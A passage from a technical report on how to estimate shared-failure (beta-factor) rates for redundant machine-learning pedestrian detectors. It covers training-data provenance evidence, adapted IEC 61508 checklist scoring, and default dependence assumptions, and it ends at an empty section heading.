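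### How often the records are missing

Even basic facts about datasets are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70% of them, with an error rate above 50%. A license is usually one line that the creator has already chosen. Recording who labeled each example takes far more effort, so those records are probably missing at least as often.

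The companies behind the largest models publish little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes/no indicators of disclosure, and the average score was 41. On the 12 indicators about how companies acquired their data, including the instructions and working conditions of the people who produced it, the average was 31%. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer account for most of that, and the other ten averaged 15%. On the size, composition and accessibility of the data, all 13 companies averaged 15%, and eight scored zero.

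Showing separateness requires records from both companies in a pair, so a smaller share of pairs than of companies can be checked. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which models theirs derived from, so only 21 of the 78 possible pairs (27%) consist of two companies that did. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, so nobody could compare licensed sources for any pair.

These scores measure what companies publish, and their internal records may be better. But companies also seem to lack some of this information themselves. The UK's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers of generative models, and the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information. Developers who don't know this are unlikely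 to know who labeled each image.

A legal duty alone has not produced the records quickly. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI and Google seven months after the EU made training-data summaries compulsory for new models. They reviewed five summaries from other developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The one for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks, so cost does not seem to be the main obstacle.

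The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Later that month, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

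No comparable audit covers suppliers of pedestrian detectors. These suppliers should find it easier to keep records than developers of language models do, because their datasets are smaller and they have contracts with the companies that label the data. But instructions can pass through several vendors before reaching a labeler, and each vendor would have to keep its part of the record.

### Four grades of evidence

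An assessor needs to distinguish a supplier's assurance from a record that somebody has checked. The following scale is illustrative and does not come from any standard.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare statement | "Our data and labelers are separate" | Who is responsible for the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| 2. Developer's documents | Datasheets, guidelines, lists of labeling companies | Whether the documented histories overlap | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |
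| 3. Records that can be cross-checked | File hashes, invoices, labeling logs, signed attestations | Whether particular facts agree across independent records | Whether every relevant record is there |
| 4. Independent audit | An outside party's examination of both histories, including subcontractors | Separateness to a stated depth, within the limits of the sample | Anything nobody recorded, or whether the detectors fail independently |

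Grade 1 is weaker than it looks because supplier A normally has no access to supplier B's history. Supplier A can at most describe its own history, so it can't know that the two are separate. Grade 1 could still satisfy the Annex D item for separate designers, which requires no documentary evidence.

With documents from both developers, an assessor can at least compare them. In the earlier example, the assessor would find firm R in the lists of subcontractors if both suppliers had included it. They might leave it out without meaning to deceive, because a labeling company doesn't always tell its customers who does the work.

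Cross-checking can reveal such omissions. If company P invoiced supplier A for 400,000 labeled images but P's staff appear in the labeling logs for only 200,000, someone else must have labeled the rest. The two records must come from different parties, or from systems that the supplier could not easily edit. A supplier's spreadsheet that agrees with its datasheet is still only grade 2, since the same person may have written both. Records made during the work are also more convincing than a list someone reconstructed from memory years later.

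An auditor can trace a random sample of images instead of all of them. If 1% of detector A's labels came from a firm that also worked for supplier B, a random sample of 300 labels would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. An auditor who traces 300 labels and finds none from a shared firm can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 1%. But a share that small could still include every label on a wheelchair user, so the auditor should take a separate sample from each rare kind of pedestrian that matters for safety.

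Each claim needs its own grade. If a supplier has hashes and campaign logs for its images but only a company name for its labelers, the claim about sources would get grade 3 and the claim about labelers grade 2. For each claim, a pair of detectors can get no higher grade than the less well-documented detector would. If detector A has audited labeling records and detector B has only a statement, the claim that their labelers were separate gets grade 1.

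The grade measures the quality of the evidence, whether it supports or contradicts a claim of separation. For example, an audit that finds the same guideline was used for both detectors is grade 4 evidence that the guidelines were not separate.

### Comparing confidential records

Suppliers have good reasons to keep these records private, because the choice of images and the wording of a guideline may make one detector better than a competitor's. The European Commission cites trade secrets as the reason for requiring so little detail about licensed data. Mondaq reports that California's law does not define how much detail a developer must give.

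Both laws concern publication, but an assessor only needs access to the records. The simplest arrangement is for an independent party, such as a certification body, to read both suppliers' records under a confidentiality agreement. That party could then tell the assessor how much the histories overlap without showing either supplier the other's files. It might report, for example, that 40% to 50% of each detector's labels came from the same firm and that both guidelines derive from one document.

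If the suppliers don't want the independent party to see their lists either, they can agree on a secret key and use it to turn every entry, such as an image hash or a subcontractor's registration number, into a code. The independent party receives only the codes and counts how many appear on both lists. Without the key, it cannot work out what the codes stand for. Ordinary hashes would not be safe for names, because anyone could hash a list of known labeling companies and look for matches. Cryptographic methods known as private set intersection also let two parties find common entries without a third party.

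Comparing encoded lists finds only exact matches. "R Ltd" and "R Limited" would get different codes, and so would two slightly different copies of an image. Guidelines are the hardest case, because a rule to skip half-hidden pedestrians is just as dangerous when worded differently. Somebody has to read both guidelines, and the agreement should allow that person to report any dangerous rule the two share, even if this reveals part of each.

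A supplier could also leave an entry off its list, and encoding would make the omission harder to notice. The independent party therefore needs enough access to invoices and logs to check that each list is complete. Without that check, an encoded comparison is only as reliable as the developers' documents it is based on, so it is grade 2.

The carmaker is best placed to arrange this because it buys both detectors. Before labeling starts, it can write into both contracts that the supplier must name its subcontractors, keep the guideline's history and allow a confidential comparison. Later, a supplier may find that its own contract with a labeling company or data vendor forbids disclosure. Wan and colleagues generally gave companies credit for explaining such a restriction, or for naming the party that held information they lacked. An assessor can't treat an explanation as evidence of separateness,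 but can use it to work out whom to ask next.

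## How could the checklist award points for separate data and annotation?

The simplest way would be to add three questions to Annex D, on sources, labelers and guidelines, each worth the 2 points that a logic subsystem earns for separate designers. Those 6 points would seldom change β, and when they did, the change would usually be too large. A separate score for the misses that two models share works better, as long as good answers to some questions can't make up for a missing answer to another.

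### Why a few extra points rarely matter

The band from 45 to 70 is 25 points wide, so if a system's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in it, adding 6 points would move the score into the next band about a quarter of the time. The diverse system in IEC's worked example would go from 59 to 65 and keep its β of 2%. The new points could never help a logic subsystem that already scores above 70, because the highest possible score would rise only from 112.5 to 118.5 and the next band starts at 120.

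When the points raise a system's score past 70, β falls from 2% to 1%, which implies that separate data prevented half of all shared failures. In the experiments with different training data, joint failures fell by 6% to 35%. Most pairs of detectors would therefore get no credit for separate data, and a few would get too much.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF also criticize the low sensitivity of Annex D in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They note that even separating two components better may not change β. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggest β values of 11% to 20% for seven groups of sensors, valves and similar equipment. The industry's handbook had 5% to 7%, and Annex D allows at most 10% for such equipment. The team's estimates may be somewhat high because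 it also counted simultaneous failures of similar components that were not redundant with each other.

Making each data question worth more points would not solve the problem. At 10 points each, three questions would together halve β for every logic subsystem that scores between 45 and 70, and each would count for more than using different electrical technology, which earns 7. The checklist would still cap β for logic at 5%, but the two pedestrian detectors in the earlier example had a β of 19% with no shared data.

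### Ways to combine the answers

Because the checklist adds its points together, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) lists 3 points for a logic subsystem with separately routed signal cables and 3 for separate cabinets. Two detectors with unknown data sources, labelers and guidelines would not earn 6 points for data and annotation, but could make them up with separate cables and cabinets, which don't affect which pedestrians their models miss.

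Annex D's rule that each category should supply at least 5% of the total points is a weak safeguard. In a system with 80 points, two of the three data questions would satisfy it, so the developers could leave the origin of the guidelines unknown.

Multiplication has a different weakness. No value can be above 1, so adding a question to the checklist can lower β and make the same system look safer, but it can never raise β. In the earlier example of Johnston's method, one strong defense brings β down to 0.083 even though the other 18 are nearly useless. Adding three values of 1.0, for unknown sources, labelers and guidelines, would leave β at 0.083.

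*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) sorts 37 questions from IEC 61508 and 33 from other methods into ten categories, then rates each category as a whole. A category's support is high if it has full marks, medium if it has at least half, and low otherwise. High support adds 1 point to the total, medium adds 5 and low adds 10, so more points mean more dependence. The assessor divides the total by its maximum of 100, then multiplies by a ceiling of 10% for a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one or 30% for a poor one.

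Their example is a set of pressure sensors that protect a petrochemical plant, in a company with a strong safety culture. One category has high support, seven have medium and two have low:

β = (1 × 1 + 7 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 100 × 10% = 5.6%

This method can accommodate new categories because nobody has to choose a weight for each question. But a data category would have little influence on β. It would raise the maximum to 110, and β would be 5.2% with high support for separate data and 6.0% with low support.

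The method also counts "not applicable" as "yes". In the example, 4 of the 15 answers about separation are "not applicable", which makes no difference because the other 11 are all "yes". But in a category with ten questions, five "not applicable" and five "no" would earn medium support. A supplier that kept no labeling records could mark half the questions about labelers as "not applicable" and get the same rating as one that had proved a "yes" for half of them. A safer rule is to leave questions marked "not applicable" out of both the score and the maximum, and to allow that answer only when what the question asks about does not exist, for example when neither detector started from a pre-trained model.

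Hauge and colleagues start from a β based on recorded failures and adjust it. Each cause on their checklist has a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. The assessor multiplies each weight by one of four factors:

- 3.0 if there is no measure against the cause
- 1.0 if the protection is average for the industry
- 0.5 if the protection is better than average but has a limited or undocumented effect
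- 0.1 if documents show that the measure is highly effective

In the example for shutdown valves, the results add up to 0.79, so β falls from 12% to 12% × 0.79 = 9.5%. The method has no bands, so every improvement changes β. It also has a useful answer for questions that come too early in a project, which keeps their ordinary weight and gives no credit. But "not applicable" removes the weight altogether. In the example, failure of a shared hydraulic or air supply is marked "not applicable". With its ordinary weight, β would have been 10.1%.

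Unlike these rules, a weakest-category limit would stop good answers from outweighing a missing one. β could not fall below a set value until every category had proof, whatever the total score. However, while the limit applies, improvements in other categories might not lower β.

The table compares the rules for a system whose data questions are all proven or all unproven. The values 0.9 and 1.0 in the second row are invented.

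| Rule | β if all data questions are proven | β if none are |
|---|---|---|
| Addition: up to 6 points on top of a score of 59 | 2% | 2% |
| Multiplication: 0.083 times three values of 0.9 or 1.0 | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Category ratings: one data category added to the 5.6% example | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Weakest-category limit | Set by the score | No lower than the limit |

### What recorded failures suggest about the weights

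Annex D gives more points for technical design than for the way people work, and railway records suggest this emphasis may be wrong for some industries. In the 2026 thesis, Govardhan Rao examined 30 common-cause events from 2020 to 2024 at Alstom, a train manufacturer. Operational causes, such as poor training or documentation, accounted for 63% of the events, design causes for 34% and environmental causes for 3%. Rao calculates that 52% of Annex D's points are for defenses against design causes, 28% for environmental causes and 20% for operational causes.

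Documentation that lacked detail was the most common single cause, with five events. One other event came from a mistake in a document, and another from maintenance documentation. Annotation guidelines are also documents that many people follow, so these events are a reason to give guidelines more than a minimal weight.

They are too few to determine the weight, and all come from one company. Design failures may also be rare at Alstom because its design defenses work, in which case lowering the points for those defenses would be a mistake. The balance differs between industries too. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues assign 45% of the weight to design, 20% to the environment and 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications.

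Even good failure records leave β uncertain. Among 346 level sensors, Hauge and colleagues found 54 dangerous failures that self-tests had not detected, 13 of which belonged to three common-cause events. Three standard ways of estimating β from those counts gave 13%, 18% and 24%. No comparable records exist for pairs of pedestrian detectors.

### An illustrative data score

Engineers have adapted the checklist before. Govardhan Rao's *Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System* (2024) cites IEC 62061, a machinery standard that uses only some of the questions, and IEC 61131-6, which selects defenses for programmable controllers. In 2024, Park, Park and Lee added items for newer technologies and took the values from failures at nuclear plants.

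None of these adaptations seems to cover training data. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of the β model. The versions that rely on expert judgment consider 39 factors between them, none of which concerns training data or labels.

The following scheme is illustrative and does not come from any standard. It keeps Annex D's score, S, for hardware and adds a separate data score, D, for the misses that two models share:

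β = β₀ × (1 − D/100)

Here β₀ is the β of a pair of detectors that share the same image source, pre-trained model, labelers and guideline. Each point of D represents a 1% reduction in shared misses, so every question affects β.

| Category | Question | Evidence grade required | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Did separate campaigns collect the training images, in different places or conditions, with no dataset in common? | 3 | 10 |
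| Sources | Did the detectors start from different pre-trained models, with different training data? | 3 | 10 |
| Labelers | Did any person, firm or box-proposing model that worked on both datasets supply less than 1% of each detector's labels? | 4 | 5 |
| Guidelines | Did separate authors write the labeling rules without copying from each other or a common document, and do both sets of rules meet the safety requirement? | 3 | 10 |
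| Test labels | Did people who labeled for neither detector label the test images, under a third guideline? | 3 | 0 |

The checklist must not award points for data or annotation that is separate in name only. One question that Govardhan Rao and colleagues use gives credit for different manufacturers only if the products are "not re-badged", meaning not the same product under two brand names. The question about labelers applies this idea to people, so two companies that use the same subcontractor don't qualify. Another of their questions gives credit for developing redundant systems from separate requirements. Both detectors here have the same requirement, to find every pedestrian the car might hit, so this checklist's question is about the labeling rules instead.

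Most questions need grade 3 evidence, meaning independent records that agree. Questions about labelers need grade 4 evidence, meaning an outside audit, because a list of suppliers may leave out subcontractors. The auditor's sample has to be large enough to support the 1% figure. Someone also has to read both guidelines to look for shared rules.

Data sources get the most points because researchers have measured how different data affects joint failures. Joint failures fell by about 20% on average in Krishna and colleagues' experiments with different pre-training text. The ImageNet pairs with different data had 15% to 35% fewer joint failures, but they also differed in architecture. If the difference in architecture contributed the 4% to 15% found for architecture alone, the data accounts for roughly 11% to 20%. These experiments don't show that new images and a new pre-trained model would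 each bring a 20% reduction, so the two questions share 20 points, and the even split between them is a guess.

The reduction could be larger for a good detector. The models in these experiments were wrong much more often, so more of their joint failures happened by chance, and separate data cannot remove those.

The points for labelers and guidelines are judgments from indirect evidence. Guidelines get twice as many points as labelers because one change in the instructions affected all five workforces that Rädsch and colleagues studied, but individual workers' habits mattered a lot in the smallest dataset that Geva and colleagues examined and hardly at all in the largest. Neither team measured joint failures, so labelers and guidelines together get fewer points than the sources.

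Separate test labels earn no points because they don't change which pedestrians the detectors miss. They are still on the list, since a test set labeled under a shared guideline can hide those misses.

A category is unproven if either detector's records fall short of the required grade or if the answer to any of the category's questions is "no". While any category is unproven, β cannot fall below a limit, L, whose value depends on what an assessor should assume about undocumented data. If β₀ is 30%, the score alone would give a β of 21% with only the labelers unproven, 22.5% with only the guidelines unproven, and 25.5% with no points for sources. L must therefore be above 25.5% to raise β in all three cases. An L of 30% would cancel all credit until every category was proven.

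### Scoring the two detectors

The β₀ of 30% is close to the 31% in the earlier invented example of two detectors with a shared guideline. Suppose that auditors have complete records for the Hamburg and Turin detectors, and that an independent firm labeled the test images under its own guideline. The table scores the pair as the suppliers built it and again after they have removed every overlap. It assumes that each detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and it omits L.

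| | As first built | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Hamburg and Turin: 10 | Hamburg and Turin: 10 |
| Pre-trained model | Both used network N: 0 | Different networks and data: 10 |
| Labelers | Firm R worked for both: 0 | No shared workforce: 5 |
| Guidelines | Both derive from one document: 0 | Separately written rules: 10 |
| Data score, D | 10 | 35 |
| β | 27% | 19.5% |
| Pedestrians both miss, per 100,000 | 275 | 201 |

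A pair of detectors does not earn points just for having complete records. In the first column, the records show that the pair shares three of the four things the score covers, so L would also apply. If the detectors shared the image source as well, they would jointly miss about 305 pedestrians in 100,000. Removing every overlap would prevent about a third of those joint misses, whereas detectors that failed independently would jointly miss only 10 in 100,000.

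The point values are uncertain enough to change the result noticeably. If each were halved, β after the changes would be about 25%, and if each were 50% higher, it would be about 14%. An assessor should report a range like this alongside the 19.5%.

Hardware failures need a separate calculation. With the failure rate and yearly inspection used earlier, and a β of 2% from Annex D, both computers would be out of action on about 11 of 100,000 demands. Better cabling might lower that β to 1%, which would reduce the 11 demands to 7. Both models would still miss the same 201 pedestrians, so cabling should not earn points toward the models' β.

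A developer who plans to hire a second labeling company can't claim the points until there are records to check. Answers to the early questions in the method of Hauge and colleagues also earn no credit until there is something to check. The assessor also has to repeat the scoring after retraining, since giving both detectors the same new images creates an overlap.

### Three detectors, two with the same labeling company

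Suppose the car has a third detector, C, and that only A and B share a labeling company. All other data questions have a proven "yes" for every pair. A β for two channels can't describe this arrangement, but Shorthill and colleagues use a modified beta-factor model, published by Kančev and Čepin in 2012, in which a component can belong to several groups. Each group has its own β, and the shared part of a component's failures is the sum over its groups:

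β_total = β₁ + β₂ + …

The remaining fraction, 1 − β_total, consists of failures that affect only that component. Each group's β covers only failures of the whole group, so the model doesn't also count a joint failure of A and B as a failure of all three.

A, B and C form one group. Its β is 19.5%, the value every pair would have without the shared company. A and B lose the 5 points for labelers, which raises their pair's β to 21%. They therefore also form a second group, whose β is the difference, 1.5%. A and B each fail alone in 79% of their misses, and C in 80.5%.

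The table shows the expected number of system failures per 100,000 pedestrians if each detector misses 1%, again leaving L aside.

| How the analyst treats the shared company | Any one detector can brake | Two detectors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 195 | 214 |
| Puts A and B in a second group | 195 | 229 |
| Assumes that all three share it | 210 | 229 |

If any one detector can brake, the overlap between A and B hardly matters because C learned from other people's labels. If two must agree, the same overlap adds about 15 failures. Assuming that all three used the same labeling company is simpler and gives the right answer when two must agree, but it overstates the failures when any one can brake.

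These figures undervalue C, because the model assumes that every miss in the three-detector group affects all three detectors. In the earlier example, where each detector misses a fifth of half-hidden pedestrians, two separately developed detectors both miss 200 in 100,000. A third would miss only a fifth of those, so all three would miss 40, but the β model would predict about 190. Its assumption is more accurate for a fault that affects all three detectors every time, such as a rule that makes them all ignore people on scooters.

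The modified model also assumes that the components are identical and have the same failure probability. If the βs of a component's groups add up to more than 1, Shorthill and colleagues describe scaling them down to sum to 1.

### Counting the same cause twice

Subtracting 19.5% from 21% matters because both numbers include pedestrians who are hard for any detector to see. An analyst who instead entered 19.5% for the group of three and 21% for A and B would conclude that 40.5% of A's misses were shared.

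The reactor study by Shorthill and colleagues may contain an overlap of this kind. Each processor belongs to the group of all eight, which has a software β of 0.429, and to the pair in its division, which has a software β of 0.568. These add up to 0.997, so only 0.3% of a processor's software failures are independent. But both scores include 23,976 points for identical software, which is one cause shared by all eight. With the difference method, the pair's β would be 0.139, and 43% of the failures would be independent. The team expected shared failures to dominate in a system with identical software, so the high total may still be realistic there, but two detectors with different models would need more care.

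The data score could also count a benefit twice if the assessor takes β₀ from the finished detectors. Suppose testers measure a β of 20% for these detectors, and the assessor reduces it by 35% for separate data, to 13%. The detectors already had separate data when the testers measured them, so the 20% already includes that benefit. β₀ has to come from a pair of detectors that share their data.

The measures covered by different questions may also prevent some of the same misses. Suppose one supplier's labelers follow a guideline to skip half-hidden pedestrians, and its images contain few of them anyway. Changing both the guideline and the images would then reduce shared misses by less than the sum of the two scores. If each change removes its percentage of the shared misses left by the others, the full set removes about 31% of them, and β is 20.8%. If separate labelers and guidelines prevent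 only misses that separate sources would have prevented anyway, β is 24%. Without an experiment that varies these factors one at a time, an assessor can't tell which assumption is closest to the truth.

### Diversity on paper

Any scoring system gives developers a reason to do whatever earns points. A carmaker could hire a second labeling company just before the assessment and have it approve the first company's boxes. This would earn no points on the question about labelers, because the first company would still have supplied labels for both detectors. Rewording an existing guideline should also earn no points, if the person who reads both versions recognizes the same rules.

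A second annotation company can also be truly separate but do worse work. Hiring careless workers to label detector B's data, like those from the online marketplace that Rädsch and colleagues studied, could earn 5 points and lower β from 30% to 28.5%. But if their labels raised B's miss rate from 1% to more than about 1.11%, the expected number of joint misses would rise. This calculation uses the geometric mean of the two miss rates, the usual workaround for channels that differ. An assessor should therefore check that the expected number of joint misses falls along with β.

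Image sources are harder to judge. Two fleets could film in different cities and share no datasets, yet both record mostly adults on sunny streets. Their records would prove that the collections were separate, but the detectors might learn almost the same thing. Before giving the 10 points, the assessor could ask each supplier to identify situations that its collection covers much better than the other's, such as night driving or the streets around hospitals, and then count the images of each.

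## What dependence should be assumed when provenance cannot be shown?

If nobody can show whether two detectors' data, labelers and guidelines were separate, only β = 1 is certain to be high enough. At that value, the second detector gets no credit for seeing pedestrians that the first one misses. A lower default needs evidence, such as proof that the detectors use different models and a measured β for similar models that share all their data. The usual hardware defaults, from 5% to 30%, come from expert judgment and failures of equipment such as valves and sensors.

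### The strict answer

Suppose detector A misses a pedestrian with probability p₁ and detector B with probability p₂. Every pedestrian that both miss is one that A misses, so joint misses cannot be more common than p₁. The same reasoning applies to B. Without further information,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician who proved in 1935 that no narrower range is possible without information about dependence. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) propose them in place of the unjustified assumption that failures are independent.

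If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians, both miss the same pedestrian between 0% and 1% of the time. At the upper limit, β is 1 and the pair is no better than one detector. Ferson and colleagues give a narrower range, from p₁p₂ to min(p₁, p₂), for failures that can only be positively dependent. This range probably applies to two cameras, since fog and parked vans obstruct both. It raises the lower limit from 0% to 0.01% but leaves the upper limit at 1%.

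When the detectors' miss rates differ, setting β = 1 can overstate how often both miss. If A misses 1% of people and B misses 4%, the usual workaround applies β to the geometric mean, 2%, although at most 1% of people can be missed by both. The assessor should use the lower miss rate instead. Correlation can understate dependence. Even if B misses everyone that A misses, the correlation φ is only 0.49 for this pair, which looks like moderate dependence.

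With three detectors, β = 1 can be too low. Suppose each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and two must agree before the car brakes. β = 1 gives a system failure rate of 1%. But if every pedestrian missed by any detector were missed by exactly two, the system would fail for 1.5% of pedestrians, which is worse than a single detector.

False alarms need the opposite assumption. The car brakes if either detector raises a false alarm, so false braking is rarest when the two detectors' false alarms coincide. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that positive dependence makes joint failures more likely than they would be under independence, and makes it less likely that at least one component fails. In an example from *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two steps of an AI agent each fail 5% of the time. The measured correlation lowers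 the chance that at least one step fails from 9.75% under independence to 8.33%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%. An assessor who assumes β = 1 for misses should therefore still add the two detectors' false-alarm rates.

### The defaults side by side

The table applies the available defaults to two detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians.

| Default | β | Both miss, per 100,000 | Origin |
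|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0% | 10 | No shared causes |
| Annex D's lowest band, logic | 5% | 59 | Committee judgment about hardware |
| Annex D's lowest band, sensors and final elements | 10% | 108 | Committee judgment about hardware |
| Field values from Hauge and colleagues | 11–20% | 118–206 | Oil and gas maintenance records |
| Humphreys' ceiling | 30% | 305 | Dependent-failure values published by the 1980s |
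| Software ceiling from Shorthill and colleagues | 99.9% | 999 | Judgment about identical software |
| Fréchet bound | 100% | 1,000 | Proof |

The ceilings of 10% to 30% in Govardhan Rao and colleagues' checklist fall within the same range as the other hardware values.

The choice of default dependence affects joint misses more than the answers to the data questions do. Raising the default from 5% to 100% multiplies joint misses by 17, while earning all 35 points in the illustrative data score reduces them by about a third.

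Annex D has no separate answer for "unknown". A logic subsystem that earns no points falls in the band below 45, so its β is 5%. An assessor with no information about two detectors could follow the table and conclude that 95% of their failures are independent. But the committee chose the 5% maximum for hardware, not software.

### What the oil and gas records show

Hauge and colleagues' study is useful here because its β values come from recorded failures. The team reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, covering three to four years, with the operators' specialists in meetings of three to five days. They counted components of the same kind that failed from the same root cause within a specified time, usually during the same test.

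The table covers dangerous failures that self-tests had not detected. The estimates vary because the team used three formulas.

| Equipment | Failures | Failures in common-cause events | Estimates of β | Suggested β | Earlier handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 10–24% | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 13–23% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 36–52% | 20% | 5% |
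| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11–22% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 16–27% | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15–29% | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 13–43% | 15% | 6% |

For shutdown valves, the simplest formula divides the 68 failures in common-cause events by all 279 failures, which gives 24%. The second treats each of the 12 common-cause events as a failure of only two valves:

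β = 2 × 12 / (211 + 2 × 12) = 10%

Here 211 is the number of valves that failed alone. The third formula estimates the chance that a particular valve fails along with another. It gives 16%, but the result depends on how many valves the analyst thinks each cause could have reached. Hauge and colleagues gave this formula the most weight, then adjusted the results by judgment. For fire dampers, they suggested 20%, which is below all three estimates, because the estimates were so high.

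β differed widely between sites, which the averages do not show. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. At one site, every dangerous fire-damper failure belonged to a common-cause event, so an assessor who used the suggested 20% there would have underestimated β by a factor of five.

Operators had also failed to recognize many of the shared failures. When several similar components failed in the same way, staff had recorded each failure separately. A developer who logs detector A's and detector B's misses in different databases could make the same mistake.

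Hauge and colleagues did not estimate β for logic units because none of the sites had a tagging system for them and there were too few failures. The study therefore gives no β value even for the computers that run the two detectors.

### Can a hardware default carry over to trained models?

The best argument for using a hardware default is that recorded hardware failures include design mistakes as well as wear. Eleven of the shutdown valves were a type that opens on failure, although the plant needed valves that close. Another 19 closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were poorly designed. One bad decision affected many valves, much as one bad annotation guideline can affect two detectors.

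However, three quarters of the shutdown valves' failures affected only one valve. Equipment wears, leaks and corrodes at different speeds, and these separate failures keep β low. A trained model does not wear out. Its misses come from difficult images, gaps and mistakes in its data, and random choices during training. Two detectors share the difficult images even when they are fully separate, and if nobody knows where their data came from, they may also share its gaps and mistakes.

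The experiments on image models suggest much higher values. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' comparison, the errors that ResNet-50 shared with classifiers of other architectures, nearly all trained on the same images, correspond to a β of 67% to 77%. These models were wrong about a quarter of the time, so their β may not apply to a detector that misses 1%. However, Doran and Reif's digit classifiers were far more accurate and also often failed together.

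These results show that a β of 5%, 10% or even 30% can be far too low for two models that share their data, though none of them establishes a β for pedestrian detectors. An assessor without provenance records cannot rule out that the detectors share data.

### A ready-made ladder from human reliability

Analysts who study human error have long needed a default for dependence. If a control-room operator makes one mistake, the next may be more likely, but there are seldom enough records to calculate by how much. The most widely used scale has five levels and comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278, 1980).

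The table applies the levels to two detectors with the same miss probability, p.

| Level | Chance that B misses if A has missed | At p = 1% | Both miss, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 15% | 151 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) combine the five formulas into one:

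P(B misses | A misses) = a + (1 − a)p

The degree of dependence, a, can be zero (0), low (5%), moderate (14.3%), high (50%) or complete (100%). For two detectors with equal miss rates, a equals the error correlation φ, so an assessor can compare these levels with published correlations. ImageNet model pairs trained on different data had a φ of 0.37 to 0.65, and pairs with different architectures had 0.60 to 0.71. All of these correlations are above the moderate level and many are above the high level, so an assessor with no records would have to choose complete dependence.

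The levels are no better calibrated than Annex D's points. Yang and Park report that the original values had no documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used the original values unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park estimated a from the errors of student operators on a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, and every pair failed together at least once, so the estimates probably overstate typical dependence. They found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen, but 28 points higher when they required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on it are parts of one job. A difference between two actions therefore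 does not always make them more independent, and the same may be true of a difference between two datasets.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains that existing methods set the level of dependence by what two actions have in common, such as personnel or location. Its newer model is based instead on how the first mistake changes the conditions for the second. That suits an operator whose first error leaves the plant in a different state. The older approach of counting shared factors suits redundant detectors better, because a miss by detector A does not change detector B's input.

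### Splitting the failure probability by cause

An assessor could use β = 1 for failures that training data might have caused and an ordinary hardware β for the rest. Bao and colleagues similarly divide the failures of processors in a reactor's shutdown system. Each processor has a failure probability of about 0.000048 from hardware and 0.000187 from software. With a β of 4.5% for hardware and 42.9% for software, the probability that all eight processors fail together is 0.000082. Using the hardware β for both parts would give 0.000011, about an eighth as much.

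The same division works for the two detectors' computers. With the failure rate and yearly inspection used earlier, one computer is out of action on about 440 of 100,000 demands, and both are out of action on 11. If β = 1 applies only to the models' misses, both channels fail on about 1,010 of 100,000 demands. If it also applies to the computers, both fail on about 1,430. Engineers can justify the lower figure because they can tell a failed computer from a working one whose model missed a person.

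Dividing the models' misses by cause is harder. Suppose data and labels cause 0.3 percentage points of each detector's 1% miss rate, and the other 0.7 points have a β of 10%. Both detectors would then miss the same 374 pedestrians per 100,000. If data and labels cause 0.6 points, that number rises to 641. The result depends almost entirely on the share of misses caused by data and labels, which nobody can measure without provenance.

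For example, the guideline to skip half-hidden pedestrians raises a detector's miss rate for them from 5% to 35%, so it accounts for 30 of every 35 misses. Yet an engineer could not tell from a single miss whether the guideline or the parked car caused it, and if the guideline is lost, the engineer might blame the car every time.

A β of 10% for the remaining misses is also hard to justify. In the earlier example, detectors that shared nothing had a β of 19%, because half-hidden pedestrians are hard for both to detect. An assessor should therefore separate computer failures from model misses without subdividing the model misses.

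### The case against complete dependence

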